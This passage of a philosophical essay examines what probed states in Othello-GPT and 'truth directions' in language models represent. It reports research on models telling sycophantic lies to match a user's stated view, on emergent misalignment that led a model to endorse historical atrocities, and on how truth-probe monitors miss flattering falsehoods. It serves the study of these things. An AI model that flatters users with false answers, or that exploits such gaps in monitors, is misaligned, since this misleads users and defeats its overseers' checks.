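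In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations to distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those where the square is occupied, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. The task doesn't require this distinction, because the network should give every illegal move a probability near zero. We would expect to find the distinction in the activations if the network keeps track of most of the board and not merely a list of legal moves, but Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses it. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58, so the late shortcuts may make its predictions less accurate.

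### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

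To find out whether the models had learned the same thing, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map between the activations of one model and those of another. After mapping, the similarity between pairs ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided, but I don't think it is, because they compared the models with each other and not with a board. Two models could be alike because both had picked up the same patterns in the move lists. For this comparison they also used versions trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those versions still predicted an illegal move between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so whatever they had in common wasn't enough to predict legal moves reliably.

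In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the rules of Othello rather than the model. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. The same sequence of moves can then lead to a different board than in the standard game, so a network can't succeed in both games by using one fixed mapping from moves to boards. Linear probes could read whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every variant. In a network that had learned both the standard game and a variant, probe vectors from one game changed predictions in the other almost as well as that game's own vectors did.

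Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. In a network trained on both versions, the probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions rotated in the same way reached 0.68. Chawla and colleagues also found a single rotation that worked for the whole network. When they applied it to the activations for a standard game at any layer except the last, the network made nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game.

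A network's predictions may still be wrong in unusual games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 other sequence models, each with a probe for the state of the board. Each test started from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the model's training data, and an opponent program then tried to get the model to make an illegal move. For most models, at least one of the five programs succeeded almost every time.

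### A board or only patterns in lists of moves

Othello-GPT's inputs are lists of moves, and it has never had contact with a disc. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects these inputs to a board through "bridge principles", which include the convention that each token stands for a particular square and the rule for updating the board after a move. Given these principles, every fact about the board corresponds to a fact about the list. For example, the disc on a certain square is "yours" exactly when the list has a certain property, though stating that property would take a very long sentence. In a legal game, the two facts are either both true or both false, so we can't find a mistake that would show that the network's state represents one and not the other.

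Boards that no legal game can reach are more informative. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to match such a board, the network predicted the moves that would be legal on it. No sequence of legal moves produces that board, so the edited state is hard to read as a description of the moves so far, but easy to read as a description of a board. The states for different squares combine as discs do, even in arrangements that never occurred in training.

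But this shows only that the states have the structure of a board. We could play the same game by having people sit or stand in 64 numbered chairs, with a list of which chairs form a line. Since the states in Chawla and colleagues' network kept their structure when the tokens changed places, we can't tell from the structure alone what the tokens refer to.

Egan could accept all these findings. On her account, a value of 1, 0 or −1 for each square would be the mathematical content, and the way the program produced the games would belong to the ecological component. "Disc" and "board" would be a gloss we choose because we already know how to play Othello. The preference for "mine" over "black" is harder to explain by our interests, because it reflects how the vehicles work. Egan is a realist about vehicles, so she can agree with this and still treat "mine" as a gloss.

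A mechanist such as Piccinini would start with what the network computes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that the network first updates the state of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. To describe this procedure, we need three distinguishable states for each square and the rules that connect them, but we don't need to say that any of these states is about a disc. The mechanist must also include the shortcuts the network takes near the end of the game, because in many late positions it doesn't update the board before predicting the moves.

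Some realists count training as a source of functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that the training of language models meets the condition that genuine representations must come from a process of selection. If so, predicting legal moves can be one of Othello-GPT's task functions in Shea's sense, and the match between its states and the relative board helps explain why it succeeds. Realists can also say that these states are about something outside the network. The program that generated the training games had to follow the position after every move to keep the games legal, and those positions determined which tokens could come next. The content would then be a position in a game, which doesn't require physical discs, just as chess by post doesn't require a shared board.

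This answer works best for the distinctions that affected training. Suppose the network's state for the fourth square in our upper row gives the wrong owner, but the network still predicts the right move. That state has helped with other predictions, so a realist can still call the error a mistake about the square. If a network's predictions never distinguished two boards, the realist would not have this reason to say that it had mistaken one for the other. The content would then be no more specific than "a board on which these moves are legal".

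## Truth directions in language models: when it is unclear which task counts

Othello-GPT's task was clear because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal, but a chatbot's task is much less clear. Its developers train a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, then train it further to give answers that people prefer (*preference training*), and users then ask it about their symptoms or their taxes. "Task" can therefore mean the objective of predicting text, the objective of preference training, or the outcome that a user wants. The choice affects what we should say about a *truth direction*, a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Many researchers hope to use such directions to detect when a model is lying.

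### How to find a truth direction

Researchers start with simple statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record the activation vector at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then subtract the average vector μ from each vector h and train a linear probe. The probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

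σ(w · (h − μ))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w to fit the labels, and w is the truth direction.

The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

The statements have to be ones whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that many other properties then coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. "Paris is in France" is true, but people also commonly believe it, writers are likely to write it, and people who rate a chatbot's answers will approve of it. None of this holds for "Paris is in Australia". A direction that separates only statements like these could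 have any of the four contents, so we need less ordinary statements to tell them apart:

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Likely to be written next | Will be approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Napoleon was unusually short. | no | yes | yes | no |
| London is further north than Calgary. | yes | no | no | yes |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. | no | no | yes | yes |

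The last column assumes that the raters look things up and take the sentence about Frodo to be about the novel. Suppose a model's activation for the Napoleon sentence lies far along the direction. The model has then misrepresented Napoleon if the direction's content is "true", but not if it is "commonly believed".

### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

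Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Once we subtract the average for each group of statements, the activation is roughly

τ t_G + τ p t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a second direction whose contribution reverses under negation. True affirmative statements lie at t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements will point that way. True negated statements lie at t_G − t_P, and the probe gives them the score

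(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe takes true negated statements to be false.

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on new ones, but its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for only 10 per cent. The two were about equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for the larger share, and the probe began to work on negated sentences too.

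The product τp is 1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", which is both false and negated. So the early direction seems to register that Paris and France are associated, whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. An experimenter who tested only affirmative sentences would have mistaken this association for truth.

The wording of the statements can also mislead a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on affirmative and negated sentences about cities, the classifier was right about half the time on negated sentences about Spanish translations, while the probes were right 96 and 99 per cent of the time, so wording doesn't explain the probes' success. But a probe trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" was right about "x is smaller than y" only 7 per cent of the time in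 a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55 per cent in one with 70 billion. The classifier was always wrong on these sentences, as we would expect if it had learned which numbers tend to come first in a true sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation.

### Facts, fiction and flattery

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how these directions generalise. They wrote or collected five kinds of statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong actions. Probes for Llama-3.3-70B trained on one kind of statement scored above 0.95 on that kind and generalised well to the other four.

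Their success with fiction is relevant to our table. Neither "Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor" nor "Frodo left the Ring at home" is literally true, so a state that represented literal truth should not separate them. The direction must respond to something broader, such as what is correct given the subject under discussion. "Likely to be written" and "approved by raters" would also fit this result.

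Ying and colleagues then asked the model multiple-choice science questions twice, the second time with an invented biography of the user. The user might, for example, have a doctorate in mathematics and believe that the answer is A. If the model switched from its first answer to the user's, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies.

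In another test, the user told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement and lie together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that models contain truth directions of many degrees of generality, and that a probe's failure to generalise doesn't rule out a general direction. But training a probe only on simple facts won't find that general direction, and we can only know that a probe covers the kinds of lie its makers thought to include.

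The difficulty of the task also matters. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was almost at a right angle to the direction without the question. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transfer between sets of general-knowledge questions, but different domains mostly have unrelated directions.

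### What is true and what the model would answer

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that truth directions follow the probabilities a model gives to its own answers. A model can word the same answer in many ways, so they add up the probabilities of all its wordings. If "Mercury" has a probability of 0.3 and "It's Mercury" has 0.4, the answer Mercury has a probability of at least 0.7.

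Yu and colleagues trained probes to recognise correct answers, always labelling the correct answer as positive. They trained some probes on questions where the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, and others on questions where it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. On the same new questions, the first group did better than choosing the more probable text, and the second did worse. Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, where the only thing to learn was which answer the model gave a higher probability. These probes still tended to pick out correct answers on new questions.

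This favours "likely to be written next" over "true", but the model's beliefs could also explain it. If a model has beliefs, it will usually give a high probability to the answers it believes, including mistaken ones, so the second kind of probe may have learned to point away from what the model believed. To separate belief from probable output, we need cases where a model is likely to write something it would otherwise treat as false.

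Role-play provides such cases. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical characters. One was Charles Darwin in 1882, who would have accepted that an invisible "luminiferous aether" carries light. They took probe scores for false statements that the character would have believed and put them on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also attributed a false claim to the model, challenged it, and recorded how often the model defended the claim and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

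They compared training on 300 in-character answers with more intensive "character training", which teaches the model a written account of the character's worldview. They also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful much more generally. In the misaligned model, the statements that moved most towards "true" denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

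| Further training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model adopted the character's identity 98 per cent of the time, yet its truth scores hardly changed. This counts against interpreting the direction as "likely to be written next", since the training had made Darwin's opinions much more likely. Still, falsehoods that the character would have believed consistently scored higher than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after the training, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38. Old misconceptions were apparently closer to "true" than ordinary falsehoods even before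 the training, as we would expect if the direction responds partly to what people have believed.

A long conversation can have a stronger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes one role-play in which the model discusses the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction for factual answers stays much the same for general questions but reverses for questions about the subject of the conversation.

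Further training doesn't necessarily destroy a truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that fine-tuning had not degraded a direction fitted once to Qwen3-32B, which still separated true and false statements in 15 models, with scores between 0.94 and 1.00. In Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned Llama, however, the truth direction had turned by about 55 degrees.

### Pushing a model along the direction

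Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that they could make a model label a false statement true, or a true one false, by shifting the model's activations for that statement along a truth direction. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when someone asks it about truth. It is less clear what the direction does when a model simply answers a question.

Ying and colleagues tested this on 1,024 factual questions by adding a truth direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model. They measured the change in

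log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which improved the odds by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07, which made the odds about 7 per cent worse. When the model initially favoured the wrong answer, the specific directions made hardly any difference.

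Yu and colleagues found something similar with a vector they had built to favour correct answers. It favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. In both experiments, the direction seems to strengthen the model's existing preference instead of making its answers truer. But adding the same vector regardless of the answer gives the model no information about which answer is true, so we can't conclude that the model never uses a representation of truth in answering.

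### Which training sets the task

A task-based realist could try to settle the content by asking what training selected the state to do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* acknowledges that neither training on text nor preference training puts direct pressure on a model to represent truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we can't infer from a system's goal how it achieves that goal. Evolution didn't directly favour our ancestors for being right, but being right about some things helped them have descendants.

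This reply shows that a language model could represent truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models do have states that represent the world, independently of how we interpret them. Like the teleosemantic accounts of the frog, theirs requires that a state carry information about something in the world and that selection or learning have given it the function of doing so. The first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text that models learn from. Similarly, most of us can think about uranium even though we know about it only from what others have told us.

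To show that models can meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict tokens, from its *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more probable, so success now depends on how things are in the world. If an internal state persists through this training because it carries information about the world that leads to accurate answers, it has the function of carrying that information. It misrepresents the world when the information is wrong.

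They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Each fact can be expressed in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the facts than by memorising sentences. Othello-GPT is their main example. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, since most text has no fixed rules that make one continuation right.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference training is a relatively marginal procedure and isn't why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if this training were what gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple organisms have states with content. Their answer is fair, but it leaves open whether preference training gives states the function of tracking truth or only of tracking what raters will approve of.

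Shea's account of the frog suggests that the task that counts is winning approval, since it ties content to what directly made the behaviour succeed. In preference training, a rater's approval directly affects the weights, and truth affects them only through that approval. If raters who never look anything up prefer the answer that Napoleon was unusually short, training makes that answer more probable. By the test that favours "food" over "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's state, the content of the model's truth direction should be "will be approved by raters".

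Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with a score of 0.74 in both the large and the small Llama model before preference training and other later training. In the finished chat models, the scores were 0.62 and 0.59. Later training had moved the model's state during flattery further from its state during other falsehoods, which we wouldn't expect if the training had rewarded accuracy alone.

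Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers choose raters because they want accurate answers, and Shea allows deliberate design to set a system's task. The direction's content would then be "true" again. But developers also want a product that people enjoy using, so we would have to decide which of their intentions the direction serves.

The user's purpose is a poor guide to what a model's internal state represents. One user may want to know the height of a mountain, and another may want an advertisement for a tonic that doesn't work. If these purposes determined the content, the same state would represent different things in different conversations, even though the model hadn't changed. The user's purpose does determine whether an answer counts as a failure. A sycophantic answer may satisfy a rater and still lead to an error in someone's tax return.

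The appeal to history has the same odd consequence here as it does for the frog that lightning assembled. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained model, the copy's states would have no content until the copy had some training of its own. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that we should look for a connection to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

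In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", because a model's training is so unlike our own lives. If so, perhaps none of the four columns in our table is right. In the comments, a reader asks how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also adjust until it does what they want. A realist can answer that it may not differ in this respect, since a thermostat can also misrepresent a room's temperature.

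### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what properties an internal state needs before it is useful to call it a belief. They propose four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about things the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Truth directions often meet this condition for simple facts. But according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model can't produce grows.

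*Coherence* requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris isn't, and it should assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model wouldn't believe that it is both even and odd. The early layers in Poulis and colleagues' study fail this condition badly.

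*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state work across different subjects. Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe meets this condition fairly well, while most probes trained on a single subject don't.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose it is raining and someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should become less likely to recommend the umbrella. Nobody has tested use across a wide range of tasks, partly because we don't know in general how a model would combine its beliefs with everything else it computes. A deceptive model would also need true beliefs, but it would use them differently from an honest one.

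These conditions are stricter than Harding's, which include nothing like coherence or uniformity. They rule out "Paris and France go together", but they rule out some of the other candidates less easily. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "believed by most Westerners" can be coherent too. To choose between that and "true", we would have to test the model on statements like the ones about Napoleon and Calgary and see which property it relies on.

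They also admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If beliefs about different subjects were in different places and we couldn't predict where, saying that the model had a representation of truth wouldn't be useful to us. With better tools, we might count the same model as having one. A realist will find this odd, because improving our tools doesn't change the model, but Egan could easily accept it.

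### Using the direction to check a model's honesty

Suppose a company wants to put a truth probe on its chatbot and have staff review any answer the probe marks as false. A deflationist such as Egan would say that the direction the probe reads is real, as are its causes and effects, but that "represents truth" is a gloss. To decide whether to install the probe, the company needs to know how the probe's scores relate to the answers it wants to catch, and it can find this out without deciding what the direction represents.

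That advice is sensible. When the threshold in *Social Priors* allowed 1 per cent false positives, the median detection rate was only 50 per cent. If 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are dishonest, a monitor with those rates will catch 50 of them and flag 99 honest answers. A probe trained on simple facts would do much worse on sycophantic lies.

On Egan's account, a gloss can be mistaken even if we choose it for our own purposes, because it must fit what the state tracks. If the company calls its direction "truth" when the direction actually tracks what raters approve of, its staff will expect an alarm when the model flatters a customer with a false answer, and none will sound. A deflationist can therefore call the label "truth" a mistake, because it changes what people expect of the system in a way that choosing between "edge" and "discontinuity in the image" for a filter might not.

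A realist would say that the company has got the content wrong, and a deflationist that it has chosen a gloss that doesn't serve its purpose. Both would recommend testing the probe on cases where the candidate contents predict different results. The test becomes difficult when the company wants to monitor answers that nobody can check, such as a proposal for a new drug. The realist might appeal to the state's function and expect a state that training selected for tracking truth to keep doing so. But raters couldn't have checked such answers during training either, so we have the least reason to think that the ones they approved were true.
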